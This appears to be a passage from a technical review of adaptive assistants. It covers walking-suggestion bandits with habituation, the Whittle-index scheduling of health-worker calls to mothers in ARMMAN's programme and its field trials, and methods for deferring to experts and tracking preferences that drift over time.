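*Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes an algorithm that decides five times a day whether the HeartSteps app should suggest a short walk. It deals with habituation by tracking a dose, a running total of recent messages in which older ones count for less. It also estimates how much a higher dose will reduce the benefit of later suggestions, and compares that loss with the expected benefit of sending one now. This takes much less data than learning a full model of the person.

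The dose depends only on what the app sends, so two people who received the same suggestions have the same dose, even if one took every walk and the other took none. In Pulick and colleagues' model, the same two people could differ greatly in engagement and need different advice.

The algorithm also has some protection against a wrong reward model. The number of steps a person takes after a suggestion depends on the weather, their job and many other things that the app can't model well. A technique called action centering separates the effect of the suggestion from all of these. In its simplest form, the app sends a suggestion with a known probability π. It multiplies the observed steps by 1 − π if it sent one and by −π if it did not. If the person would take B steps anyway and E more after a suggestion, the average result is

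π(1 − π)(B + E) − (1 − π)πB = π(1 − π)E

B cancels out, so the estimated effect is right on average even if the app's model of B is wrong. Suppose π is 0.5 and a suggestion adds 40 steps. On a day when the person would take 300 steps anyway, the two possible results are 170 and −150. On a rainy day when they would take 100, the results are 70 and −50. The average is 10 in both cases, which is a quarter of 40.

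The example also shows the method's main drawback, which is that the app has to estimate an average of 10 from results that vary by hundreds. The app must also keep making some choices at random. Action centering does not protect against a wrong model of E, for instance if habituation does not depend on the dose in the way the designers assumed.

In a simulation with 37 participants, the HeartSteps algorithm did better than a standard bandit for 29 of them. The comparison tested the handling of a wrong reward model and of repeated messages together, which makes it weaker evidence about the reward model alone. *Personalized HeartSteps* has no test in which only the reward model is wrong, so the result does not show how much action centering contributed.

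A longer history of use does not necessarily make the parameter estimates reliable either. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) reports that the target population, the technology and the content of the messages all changed over the four deployments of HeartSteps. A rate of habituation estimated in one deployment may therefore be wrong for the next.

The main argument for simple methods like this one is that data are scarce. Karine and Marlin (2025), in *Enhancing Adaptive Behavioral Interventions with LLM Inference from Participant-Described States*, note that trials usually allow fewer than ten decisions a day and rarely have more than a few hundred participants. With so little data, bandits tend to outperform methods that try to learn all the long-term effects of each action, even though the bandits' assumptions are false. UCB-BOLD's results suggest that planning can still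 help if the model has only a few parameters, at least when the model's form is correct.

Karine and Marlin also suggest having participants describe in their own words how they feel, so that a language model can block a walking suggestion for someone who reports, say, a sprained ankle. Such a message can't lead to a walk, but it can still add to habituation. In simulations that included periods when people could not walk, adding this check to a standard bandit improved its results.

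Evidence from real people is more modest. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* reports a large randomised trial in which an adaptive exercise assistant significantly increased step counts in the short term. Its effect on the primary outcome, at two months, was not statistically significant. Habituation could explain the apparent fading, but so could chance. A version with fixed rules based on an initial assessment had no significant advantage.

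### Advice the person did not need

An assistant can lose its influence even if everything it says is correct. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, simulate a person who makes a series of familiar and unfamiliar decisions with an assistant whose advice is always right. Engagement θ is the probability that the person follows the advice, and it changes at a rate η:

- After advice the person did not need, θ falls to θ(1 − η).
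- After advice that prevents a mistake, or after any mistake, θ rises to θ + η(1 − θ).
- If the assistant stays silent and the person decides correctly, θ does not change.

With η = 0.3 and engagement θ = 0.8, one unnecessary piece of advice lowers engagement to 0.56, while a useful one raises it to 0.86. The assistant can observe whether a task is familiar and whether the decision was correct, but it has to infer θ.

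In an illustrative run of 100 decisions, the person alone is always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. With the planning assistant, which gave no advice on familiar tasks, the person made 91% of decisions correctly, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Steyvers and Mayer then varied one parameter at a time. The table shows some of the results as percentages of correct decisions.

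| Setting | Planned advice | Constant advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default (η = 0.3) | 86.6 | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| Engagement changes slowly (η = 0.1) | 87.0 | 80.9 | 65.1 |
| Engagement changes quickly (η = 0.5) | 86.4 | 84.9 | 65.1 |
| Person right on 80% of familiar tasks | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.1 |
| Familiarity switches half the time | 77.1 | 76.9 | 65.3 |

At the default setting, planning beats constant advice by three percentage points, half the gap in the illustrative run. It has no advantage for a person who is right on only 80% of familiar tasks, because the best policy for that person is constant advice.

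The sweep appears to compute a new policy for each setting, so it shows how the best policy varies but not what happens when the assistant has a parameter wrong. The figures do allow a rough estimate for one such error. If the person is always right on familiar tasks but the assistant's model is set to 80%, the assistant advises constantly, and accuracy is 83.6% instead of 86.6%.

Suppose the assistant makes the opposite mistake and uses the default policy for someone who is right on 80% of familiar tasks. At the default setting, an overall accuracy of 86.6% implies about 73% on unfamiliar tasks, which make up half the total. Under the same policy, this person's overall accuracy would therefore be at least 76.6%, compared with the best possible 78.2%.

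Neither error does much harm, partly because in this model every mistake makes the person more willing to listen. Someone who has switched off the alerts would not start listening again so easily. Steyvers and Mayer mention permanent disengagement as a possible extension, and they have not tested their engagement rule on real people.

The four approaches also make different assumptions about what happens when the assistant stays silent.

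| Approach | Effect of a message | Effect of a quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Pulick and colleagues | raises or lowers overall engagement | moves engagement back towards zero |
| Mintz and colleagues | weakens that kind of message | restores that kind of message |
| HeartSteps | raises the recent dose | lowers the recent dose |
| Steyvers and Mayer | raises engagement if useful, lowers it if not needed | none, unless the person makes a mistake |

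The difference matters for a patient who already exercises habitually. With a = 0.5, Pulick and colleagues' model predicts that a day without messages will reduce engagement from 2 to 1, so a pause weakens the habit. In Mintz and colleagues' model, the same pause can only make later messages more effective. An assistant could learn which model is more accurate by pausing for a few days and comparing the patient's responses before and after, but one that never pauses will not collect those data.

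## Scheduling calls to mothers from estimated transition probabilities

The assistants in the previous section mostly decide when to contact one person, but ARMMAN, an Indian nonprofit for maternal and child health, has to decide whom to contact. Its mMitra programme sends pregnant women and new mothers automated voice messages about health until the child is a year old. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of the project, reports that about 90% of the women live below the international poverty line and roughly 22% drop out within three months. A live call from a health worker can encourage a mother to keep listening, but the staff can call only a few hundred of many thousands each week, so ARMMAN uses a model of the mothers' behaviour to choose whom to call.

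### Engaged or not engaged

The model treats a mother as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Each mother has four transition probabilities, which give the chance that she will be engaged next week depending on whether she is engaged now and whether she gets a call. The assistant receives a reward of 1 for each engaged mother each week and can make only a fixed number of calls.

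This kind of problem is called a restless bandit, "restless" because the mothers who get no call also change state. An exact solution would have to consider every combination of the mothers' states, and 7,668 mothers have 2^7668 combinations. Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. Applied here, it means scoring each mother separately and calling those with the highest scores.

To find a mother's score, imagine that the assistant receives a payment every week it leaves her alone. Her Whittle index is the smallest payment that makes not calling her as good as calling. Suppose a mother who is not engaged will be engaged next week with probability p without a call and p′ with one, and an engaged mother stays engaged with probability q without a call. If a call helps her at least as much when she is not engaged as when she is, the definition gives this index for a mother who is not engaged:

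index = γ(p′ − p) / (1 − γ(q − p))

Here γ is the assistant's discount factor. The numerator is the discounted gain in next week's chance of engagement. The denominator accounts for later weeks, because a mother who is engaged next week is more likely to be engaged the week after. The index is therefore the discounted number of extra weeks of listening that one call produces if no other call follows.

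### Errors that change the list and errors that don't

Suppose mothers A and B are both not engaged, the assistant can call one of them, and γ is 0.9.

| | Mother A | Mother B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of engaging next week without a call | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of engaging next week with a call | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Chance of staying engaged | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Whittle index | 0.42 | 0.49 |

A call is more likely to get A listening again, but B would keep listening for longer, so the call should go to B. An assistant that looked only one week ahead would call A. Mate, Madaan and colleagues (2021), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, simulated groups that mixed mothers who return on their own with mothers who may leave for good once they stop listening. In these simulations, a policy that looked one week ahead could do worse than choosing at random.

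Suppose the assistant puts B's chance of staying engaged at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Her index falls to 0.39, so the assistant calls A. The error of 0.1 reverses the order even though the assistant knows exactly how both mothers respond to a call. The mistake loses 0.06 weeks of listening, about 13% of what the call to B would have achieved. If the assistant instead puts the probability at 0.9, B's index rises to 0.64 and she still gets the call. Any estimate above 0.74 leads to the right choice.

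Larger errors can be harmless if they affect everyone in a similar way. An assistant that overstates the effect of every call by half would put the chance of engagement after a call at 0.55 for A and 0.4 for B. Both indices rise by half, so the order stays the same and the same mother gets the call. With thousands of mothers, a change in the order matters only if it changes who gets a call. Like Nofshin and colleagues' AI equivalence, this standard depends on the decisions a model leads to. But this tolerance for error depends on the number of calls being fixed. An assistant that also had to decide whether a call was worth the health worker's time could schedule too many if it overstated their effect.

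*Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) examined this in ARMMAN's system and found that reducing average prediction error might not improve the system's performance and could make it worse. It recommends a measure based on Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each person moves between two rankings. In the example, the footrule is 0 when the assistant overstates every call's effect and 2 when it swaps A and B.

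### The field study

Mate and colleagues tested the index on 23,003 mothers who had registered in February and March 2021, randomly divided into three groups of about 7,668. ARMMAN used the Whittle index to choose which mothers to call in the first group, made the same number of calls in order of enrolment in the second, and initiated no calls in the third. Mothers in all three groups got the automated messages and could ask for a call themselves. Over the seven weeks of the study, the first two groups each received an average of 225 calls a week, enough to reach about a fifth of their mothers. The staff who made the calls did not know which group a mother belonged to.

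The outcome was the cumulative drop in engagement. The researchers counted how many fewer mothers were engaged each week than at the start and added up the weekly counts. The group without calls had a total drop of 1,944.

| Calls chosen by | Drop prevented | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 622 | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Order of enrolment | 101 | 5.2% | 0.740 |

The 622 prevented drops amount to about 0.4 extra weeks of listening per call, or 0.08 weeks per mother in the group. The index group's total drop was also 28.3% smaller than the enrolment-order group's, but the p-value for that difference was 0.098. The study is therefore stronger evidence that well-chosen calls work than that they outperform calls made in enrolment order.

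In the first week, all the calls scheduled by the model went to mothers who were not engaged, compared with 64% of the calls made in order of enrolment. By the seventh week, 31.2% of the non-engaged mothers called on the model's schedule had become engaged, compared with 13.7% of those called in order of enrolment. Part of this gap may reflect which mothers the model selected, because some would have re-engaged without a call.

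### Guessing the probabilities of new mothers

A new mother has no record from which to estimate her four transition probabilities. Even a mother who has been in the programme for months may never have had a call, so her record contains no evidence of how she would respond to one.

Mate and colleagues sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their engagement changed without calls, then pooled the data within each cluster to estimate all four probabilities. A few clusters still had no data on calls, so they used a rule of thumb to estimate the missing probabilities. They then trained a program to predict a mother's cluster from details collected at registration, such as her age, education, income, stage of pregnancy and who owns the phone.

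With 40 clusters, the typical error in the estimated probabilities was 0.027, compared with at least 0.22 for three other clustering methods. This comparison favours the chosen method because it groups mothers by their behaviour without calls. The comparison is less informative about new mothers, whose cluster the program has to predict.

Clustering also means that an error in one estimate affects many mothers. In the first week of the field study, the mothers selected by index came from only four clusters, and 60 of them came from a single one. If the estimate for that cluster had been too high, about a quarter of an average week's calls could have gone to the wrong people. Choosing the highest scores makes such errors more likely, because a few lucky responses to past calls can put a cluster at the top of the list.

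### Training the predictor to choose well

In the usual two-stage approach, the designer trains a model to predict the mothers' behaviour as accurately as possible, then uses its predictions to choose whom to call. In *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2022) instead trained the model to improve those choices directly.

The difference matters when no available model is fully accurate. Suppose B's true chance of staying engaged is 0.8, and one model estimates it at 0.7 while another estimates it at 0.95. Two-stage training selects the first model because it fits her behaviour better, but using that model sends the call to A. Decision-focused learning selects the second model, which sends the call to B.

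In both methods, a neural network predicts the four probabilities from a mother's registration details. Decision-focused learning then computes the indices, draws up the list of calls and estimates from past records how much listening that list would have produced. The estimate gives more weight to past decisions that the new list would probably repeat. The method then adjusts the network to increase the estimated listening.

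A slightly different probability usually leaves the list unchanged. This makes many errors harmless, but it also means that the last step usually provides no signal for adjusting the network. Wang and colleagues solve this by training with a list on which a mother's chance of getting a call rises smoothly with her index.

They tested the method in simulation, using records from the field study's enrolment-order group. Each test group had 639 mothers and 18 calls a week for seven weeks. Compared with making no calls, the two-stage method led mothers to listen to about 15 more messages, and decision-focused learning led to about 50 more. The two-stage method did no better than random selection, although its predictions were slightly more accurate than those of decision-focused learning. In synthetic tests, the advantage of decision-focused learning was largest when data were scarce. With plenty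 of data, the two-stage model's probabilities are accurate enough to produce nearly the right ranking.

Decision-focused learning takes more computing time than two-stage training. Wang and colleagues reduced this time so that it grows in proportion to the number of mothers instead of exponentially. It still rises steeply with the number of states, so describing engagement in more detail would take much more computing time. Its less accurate probabilities may also be a poor basis for other tasks, such as forecasting how many mothers will drop out.

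Verma and colleagues describe a later randomised trial that compared the two methods in the field. It split 9,000 mothers into three equal groups. One group got no calls, and the other two got 300 calls a week for six weeks. The total drop without calls was 1,765. Decision-focused learning prevented 560 of this (about 31%), and the two-stage method prevented 181 (10%). The review gives no p-value for the difference.

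The two-stage method prevented only 0.1 drops per call in this trial, compared with 0.4 for the clustering method in the first study. One possible reason is that this trial made 1,800 calls to each group of 3,000, which left less room to select the mothers who would benefit most. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation* (2024) warns that making so many calls lowers the average effect a trial can observe.

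Such trials are also hard to analyse because a call to one mother is a call that another mother in her group doesn't get, which links their outcomes. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (Mate, Wilder and colleagues, 2023) introduces an estimator that reassigns some participants between groups after the trial, where this is permissible. The paper proves that the estimator is unbiased and less noisy than comparing simple averages.

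### Planning for the worst case within intervals

Another response to wrong probabilities is to plan with a range for each one. In *Restless and Uncertain*, Killian, Xu and colleagues (2021) look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, meaning the regret under whichever probabilities in the ranges make it largest.

In the two-mother example, suppose the only unknown is B's chance of staying engaged, which lies between 0.6 and 0.9. B's index is then between 0.33 and 0.64, while A's is 0.42. For a single call, the table shows how many weeks of listening each policy could lose.

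| Policy | Loss if B's chance is 0.6 | Loss if B's chance is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Call A | 0 | 0.22 |
| Call B | 0.09 | 0 |
| Call B with probability 0.7, otherwise A | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Choosing partly at random minimizes the maximum loss, but it loses something in both cases. A planner that used the middle of the range, 0.75, would call B every time.

Killian and colleagues prove that ignoring uncertainty can lead to arbitrarily large regret. In their simplest example, the planner can call one of two people and knows nothing about how likely either is to respond. If it always calls the same person and only the other would have responded, it loses the whole reward R. Calling each with probability one half limits the loss to R/2. This robust policy halves the worst loss, and the difference between the two losses can be arbitrarily large only because R can be.

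With many people, finding the best policy is much harder. Killian and colleagues set up a game between two learning programs. One searches for policies that work well against the probabilities the other has found so far, and the other searches within the ranges for probabilities that make those policies fail. In a simulation based on ARMMAN's programme, each mother was self-motivated, persuadable or a lost cause, and most of the probabilities had a range 0.5 wide. The robust policy's maximum regret was about 50% lower than that of the best alternatives, which included planning with the bottom, middle or top of each range. The gap grew as the ranges widened.

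The method requires repeatedly training neural networks for both sides of the game, including a separate policy network for each mother. Its protection holds only if the true probabilities lie within the ranges. Killian and colleagues compare policies by their maximum regret, so the results do not show how much listening would be lost under the robust policy if the middle estimates were right. Unlike decision-focused learning, the method has not had a field trial with ARMMAN.

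### The deployed system

ARMMAN began using the restless bandit in April 2022, in a system called SAHELI that gave health workers a new list of mothers to call each week. It later switched to decision-focused learning. Verma and colleagues report that the system served more than 350,000 mothers before the research project ended in summer 2025. They conclude that a slightly inaccurate model is more valuable than an accurate one if it leads to better decisions.

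That conclusion concerns errors in the probabilities, but the form of the model can also be wrong. *Improving Health Information Access in the World's Largest Maternal Mobile Health Program* (2024) points out that SAHELI assumes the Markov property, which here means that the probabilities for a mother's state next week depend only on her current state and whether she gets a call. A mother who missed one week while travelling is therefore in the same state as a mother who has not listened for two months, and they have the same index if their other details match. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) used maternal health data to test a planner that does not make this assumption, and the planner achieved more engagement than all the baselines.

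*Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial of whether calls also change what mothers know and do. The researchers enrolled 34,453 mothers in three cohorts and compared calls chosen by decision-focused learning with no calls. For a fair comparison, they also ran the algorithm on the control group and recorded whom it would have chosen. Listening rose by 3.6% among the chosen mothers who could get a call and fell by 8.5% among the control-group mothers the algorithm would have chosen.

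Health workers who did not know which group each mother was in then surveyed some of the mothers. The table shows the three results that Dasgupta and colleagues highlight, all from the first two cohorts.

| Answer | Control | Called | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still taking calcium after delivery | 24.4% | 30.6% | 0.041 |
| Still taking iron after delivery | 23.4% | 28.3% | 0.098 |
| Gave a birth weight of 2.5 kg or more | 76.6% | 83.6% | 0.008 |

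These results are weaker evidence than the listening figures. Dasgupta and colleagues report 22 comparisons for these cohorts, and only two have p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about one. The survey also included only mothers in the intervention group who had answered the health worker's call, a condition it could not apply to the control group. Mothers who answer calls may be more attentive to health advice anyway. The researchers matched the two groups by Whittle index, which may not remove this difference. Because the control group got no calls, the trial does not show how much of any benefit came from choosing the right mothers.

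### Probabilities that change over time

All these methods learn fixed probabilities from past data. *Non-Stationary Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Provable Guarantee* (Hung, Hsieh and Wang, 2025) allows each person's transition probabilities to change. Its algorithm estimates them from a separate window of recent weeks for each person. It then plans with the most favourable probabilities consistent with those data, which encourages exploration much as UCB-BOLD's bonuses do.

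The best window length depends on how much a person changes. For a mother in the two-state model whose probabilities move by 0.5 in total over 100 weeks, the formula gives a window of 20 weeks. The designer has to know the amount of change in advance to set the window.

Hung and colleagues prove that total regret over T weeks grows at most in proportion to B^(1/4) × T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the total change in everyone's probabilities. If B is fixed, the bound on average regret per week falls as T grows, but halving it takes 16 times as many weeks. If people keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound on total regret, so the theorem no longer guarantees that average regret falls. The paper has no experiments, and it uses a simplified definition of regret that may not fully capture the effect of change.

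*Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) also allows for different rates of change, in its case among wireless devices rather than people. However, it limits the change between consecutive episodes to a small share of the total change, which suits gradual changes better than sudden ones such as the birth of a child.

Neither approach fits ARMMAN's programme well, because SAHELI calls each mother at most once, so her own record can contain at most one response to a call, however long the window. The assistant has to combine data from many mothers, and earlier participants may not resemble later ones. In the trial by Dasgupta and colleagues, mothers who registered in December 2023 listened more, even without calls, than those who registered in October and November. The survey found no significant benefit from calls in the December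 cohort, which the researchers attribute mainly to its already high level of listening.

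## Assisting people whose accuracy or preferences drift

People also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the assistant. They tire over a working day, improve with practice, or come to want something else. An assistant can learn how such changes usually unfold and plan for them, or it can adapt as it goes and rely on a guarantee that doesn't depend on predicting them.

### Deferring to an expert who tires

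*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies a system that either answers a case itself or hands it to a human expert. The system's model of the expert predicts only whether the expert will be right. "Drift" here means any change in the expert's accuracy over time, including a drop caused by fatigue that a lunch break reverses.

The best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the system to be right at that moment. Suppose the system is right on 88% of cases, and the expert on 95% in the morning and 80% in the afternoon. A system that uses only the expert's average accuracy, 87.5%, never defers and gets 88% right. One that tracks the drift defers only in the morning and gets 91.5% right. Tracking drift helps only when the expert's accuracy crosses the system's. If the expert's accuracy instead fell from 99% to 90%, both systems would always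 defer.

In the experiments, the simulated expert is right at step t with probability p_t, however hard the case is. Mou and colleagues took the curves for p_t from three sources:

- **Photographs.** A public dataset records 2,571 crowd workers who each sorted 200 small images into ten categories. Only 18 of them became more than ten percentage points less accurate in the second half. Mou and colleagues picked three of the 18 and compressed each record into 50 steps. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Annotator 1004 had a brief lapse and recovered. Annotator 54 changed more gradually.
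- **Chest X-rays.** The curve follows the working week of radiology residents, based on how closely their preliminary reports matched the final ones.
- **Hate speech.** Three invented curves cover ten tweets each. In one, accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 55%.

They compared a time-blind system with two that allow for drift. The timetable system has a separate deferral score for each step. The history system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward. It also receives feedback on whether the expert was right, though in use it gets this only for cases it deferred. The table shows the percentage of photographs that each human-machine team classified correctly.

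| System | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-blind | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Timetable | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| History | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| History, no feedback in use | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Both drift-aware systems also did better on the other two tasks. For hate speech, the history system scored 0.9 to 1.4 points higher than the time-blind one.

The X-ray result is a stress test, because Mou and colleagues amplified the residents' drift, which at a realistic size was too small to change the decision to defer. This suggests that a system could often ignore ordinary fatigue without harm. However, they also cite a workshop with 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

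Mou and colleagues also replayed the annotators' real answers and found similar gains, although annotator 54's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The replay shows that the method still works when some images are harder than others. But because they built the curves from these same answers, it does not show that an annotator would tire in the same way in another session.

### When the expert departs from the pattern

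The history system kept 89% to 98% of its advantage on photographs when it received no feedback, so most of that advantage came from the pattern it had learned in training. When the expert follows the same curve as in training, the step number gives the system most of the information it needs.

Mou and colleagues tested imperfect feedback by degrading it without retraining the system. For annotator 454, normal feedback added 0.36 points. The gain fell to 0.15 when outcomes arrived only every ten steps, to 0.27 when 30% of them were wrong, and to 0.25 when the system saw only a quarter of them. Delay probably does the most damage because old outcomes reflect how the expert performed earlier. These figures are uncertain, since the 0.36-point gain has a standard error of 0.21. For the other two annotators, feedback never added more than 0.05 points.

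Feedback matters more when the expert's accuracy departs from the curve. In another test, accuracy dropped by up to 15 percentage points for five steps and then recovered. The table gives each system's lead over the time-blind one during those steps, in percentage points.

| Annotator | Timetable, no drop | Timetable, 15-point drop | History, no drop | History, 15-point drop | Part due to feedback in the drop |
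|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 3.44 | 2.80 | 3.33 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| 1004 | 2.01 | 1.38 | 2.15 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 54 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Feedback reduced the damage, but it did not make the history system more robust than the plain timetable, which receives no feedback. For annotators 454 and 1004, the history system lost more of its lead than the timetable did. Both systems regained their usual lead once the drop was over.

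Mou and colleagues also ran the systems for ten steps beyond the 50 used in training. The expert's accuracy stayed at its step-50 level or was up to ten points higher or lower. The timetable system reused its last deferral score and stayed ahead of the time-blind system in every case. The history system kept a large lead for annotator 454, but it fell as much as 0.5 points behind for annotator 1004 and 1.6 points behind for annotator 54.

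None of these tests replaces the whole curve. In the earlier example, suppose the expert changes shifts and is now right on 80% of cases in the morning and 95% in the afternoon. A system that still defers every morning gets 84% right, which is worse than never deferring. Feedback would reveal the morning mistakes, but because the system does not defer in the afternoon, it would get no evidence that the expert is now more accurate then. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback.

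### How much of the past to remember

An assistant without a reliable forecast must estimate the person's current state from recent observations and choose how many to use. Suppose the assistant is right on 85% of cases and the expert's accuracy suddenly drops from 95% to 75%. The assistant sees every outcome and defers as long as the expert got at least 85% of the last n cases right.

| Cases remembered | Chance of wrongly not deferring, before the drop | Cases until the expected record falls to 85% | Chance of wrongly deferring, long after the drop |
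|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.6% | 5 | 24% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 10 | 23% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 20 | 10% |

A longer memory reduces noise but delays detection. Each wrong choice adds an average of 0.1 mistakes, so waiting 20 cases with the 40-case memory adds about two mistakes, while waiting five with the ten-case memory adds half a mistake. But over 100 cases before the drop, false alarms add 0.9 mistakes with the ten-case memory and almost none with the 40-case memory. The longer memory is better if such drops are rare.

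For gradual change, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, describe the trade-off with a formula. If behaviour changes by at most Δ per step, an estimate from the last r observations has an error of roughly

c/√r + rΔ

The first term is noise, where c depends on what the assistant is estimating, and the second is the error from outdated observations. The best r is proportional to Δ^(−2/3). If the change is eight times slower, the best memory is four times as long and the error is half as large.

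Unlike the window formula of Hung and colleagues, Mazzetto and Upfal's method does not require the designer to know the amount of change. It starts with a window containing only the latest observation and keeps doubling it as long as the estimates from the last r and the last 2r observations are close. They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the error that the best window would guarantee.

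But two averages count as "close" if they differ by up to four times a bound on the noise. Even if that bound were only 0.5/√r, the method would typically miss the expert's drop for about 400 cases, which is longer than most coaching programmes last. By then, the expert's average is 75% over the last 400 cases and 85% over the last 800, and this difference of 0.1 just reaches the limit of 4 × 0.5/√400.

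Forgetting everything at the same rate also discards useful information when only some of a person's preferences have changed. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who once wanted concise answers and now wants detailed ones, but still cares as much about factual accuracy. Its method chooses between responses from language models and keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each user. The latest error has a weight of 0.7, so the average responds to a change almost at once. When the error for a response exceeds the average, the method becomes less certain about that response's features and keeps the rest of what it has learned.

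In a test using 1,500 people's ratings of responses from 21 language models, with some users' preferences artificially changed, the method scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that forget everything at the same rate. Some lag is unavoidable, because feedback arrives only after each interaction. For this reason, the learned preferences lagged behind a gradually shifting target in a simulation in *PREFER* (2026), which personalises review summaries.

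### A guarantee without a forecast

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study assistance games played over T rounds, in which only the person knows what they want. In each round, the person sees their preference, which may change every round, and acts. The assistant sees the action and responds. Both then receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

Suppose that each day a patient wants a hard session, a stretch or rest, and can tell an app which one only by pressing one of two buttons. The reward is 1 each day the app suggests what the patient wants. Over 100 days, the patient wants a hard session 50 times, a stretch 30 times and rest 20 times. The best fixed arrangement uses one button for hard sessions and the other for stretches, for a total reward of 80.

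Assistance regret compares the reward with this benchmark:

assistance regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair of rules) − (reward earned)

One rule in the pair specifies which action the person should take for each preference, and the other specifies how the assistant should respond to each action. The rules stay fixed, but the assistant's responses still change with the person's preferences. With α = 1, a patient and an app that earn 60 have a regret of 20.

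Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give algorithms for the person and the assistant which guarantee that regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4) for α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.63). Average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the pair earns at least 63% of what the best fixed pair would.

In the example, the guarantee is 63% of 80, or 50.6, while an app that ignored the buttons and always suggested a hard session would earn 50. The guarantee can therefore be barely better than ignoring the person's input.

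The fraction comes from a limit on computation. With k buttons, the app can make at most k different suggestions, and each suits some of the patient's possible wishes. Choosing the k suggestions that together suit the most wishes is a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The limit need not apply to an app with two buttons and three suggestions, because it has only nine possible rules to check.

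In this method, the person uses past preferences to calculate a good pair of rules, one for themselves and one for the assistant. They follow their own rule and change the pair only about √T times. For each action the person can take, the assistant learns by trial and error which response earns the most. Tracking a target that changes p times adds a regret of about √(Tp), which is about T^(3/4) here because p is about √T.

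If the person and the assistant agree on a code in advance, the person can announce each change instead. The person enters a random sequence of actions as a signal, then spells out the assistant's new rule. This takes a few rounds per change, so total regret over T rounds grows as √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the average regret then takes four times as many rounds, instead of sixteen times as many.

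These guarantees allow for drifting preferences but depend on strong assumptions about how the person chooses. A patient would have to run the planning algorithm and, in the version with a code, sometimes press buttons unrelated to what they want that day. The guarantee also takes a very long time to become useful. If the unstated constant in the T^(3/4) bound is 1, the patient and the app in the example need more than 100 million rounds before the bound on average regret falls below 1, the largest reward possible in a round. They may do much better in practice, but the paper has no experiments.

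### Why preferences must not react to earlier rounds

The preferences can follow any sequence that doesn't depend on what the person and the assistant did in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the preferences do depend on those actions, regret can grow in proportion to T.

In the earlier example with three wishes and two buttons, the patient and the app choose their rules separately, so they cannot coordinate any random choices beyond what they have already learned from the past. Whatever they do, there is always at least one wish that the app will guess correctly no more than half the time. If the patient's next wish is always that one, the patient and the app earn at most half the possible reward. Yet one of the three wishes must come up on at most a third of the days, so a fixed pair of rules that ignored it would have earned at least two thirds. Compared with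 those fixed rules, the patient and the app lose at least a sixth of a point per day, and further learning does not help.

This calculation uses α = 1. For the 63% target, the argument shows a permanent loss only when there are five or more wishes and one fewer button than wishes, because 63% of two thirds is less than one half.

The code needs the same assumption. The person and the assistant draw the random signal after the preferences are settled, so the person is unlikely to enter it by accident. If later preferences could depend on the signal, the person could enter it repeatedly just by following them, and the assistant would mistake ordinary requests for a new rule.

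The assumption holds for moods that follow the weather, but not for a patient who wants a rest because the app suggested a hard session yesterday. The advice caused that change, so the assistant has to plan for it.

### Choosing between a forecast and a guarantee

A forecast can do better than any fixed rule that ignores time, as the morning-and-afternoon example shows. But it needs many past sequences with the same pattern. Mou and colleagues needed the expert's answer to every training image, which they had to simulate because no suitable dataset exists.

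A guarantee needs no such history, but its value depends on the benchmark. If the rules cannot use the time of day, the best fixed rule in the example is never to defer. An assistant could then have no regret and still get only 88% right, compared with 91.5% for a correct timetable.

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, prove a regret bound for deferring to experts whose accuracy and availability vary. The bound grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, even though the system sees feedback only on the option it chose. Here too, the sequence of cases and experts must not react to the system's choices. The proof also assumes that a single rule of the permitted form does as well as picking the best such rule in each round. The rule's inputs must therefore include whatever explains the experts' changes, such as the time of day.

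The system also chooses at random some of the time, which lets it discover that an expert has recovered. In round 1,000 the probability of a random choice is still 10%, and that choice may be an arbitrary answer from the system itself, which would be hard to accept in medicine.

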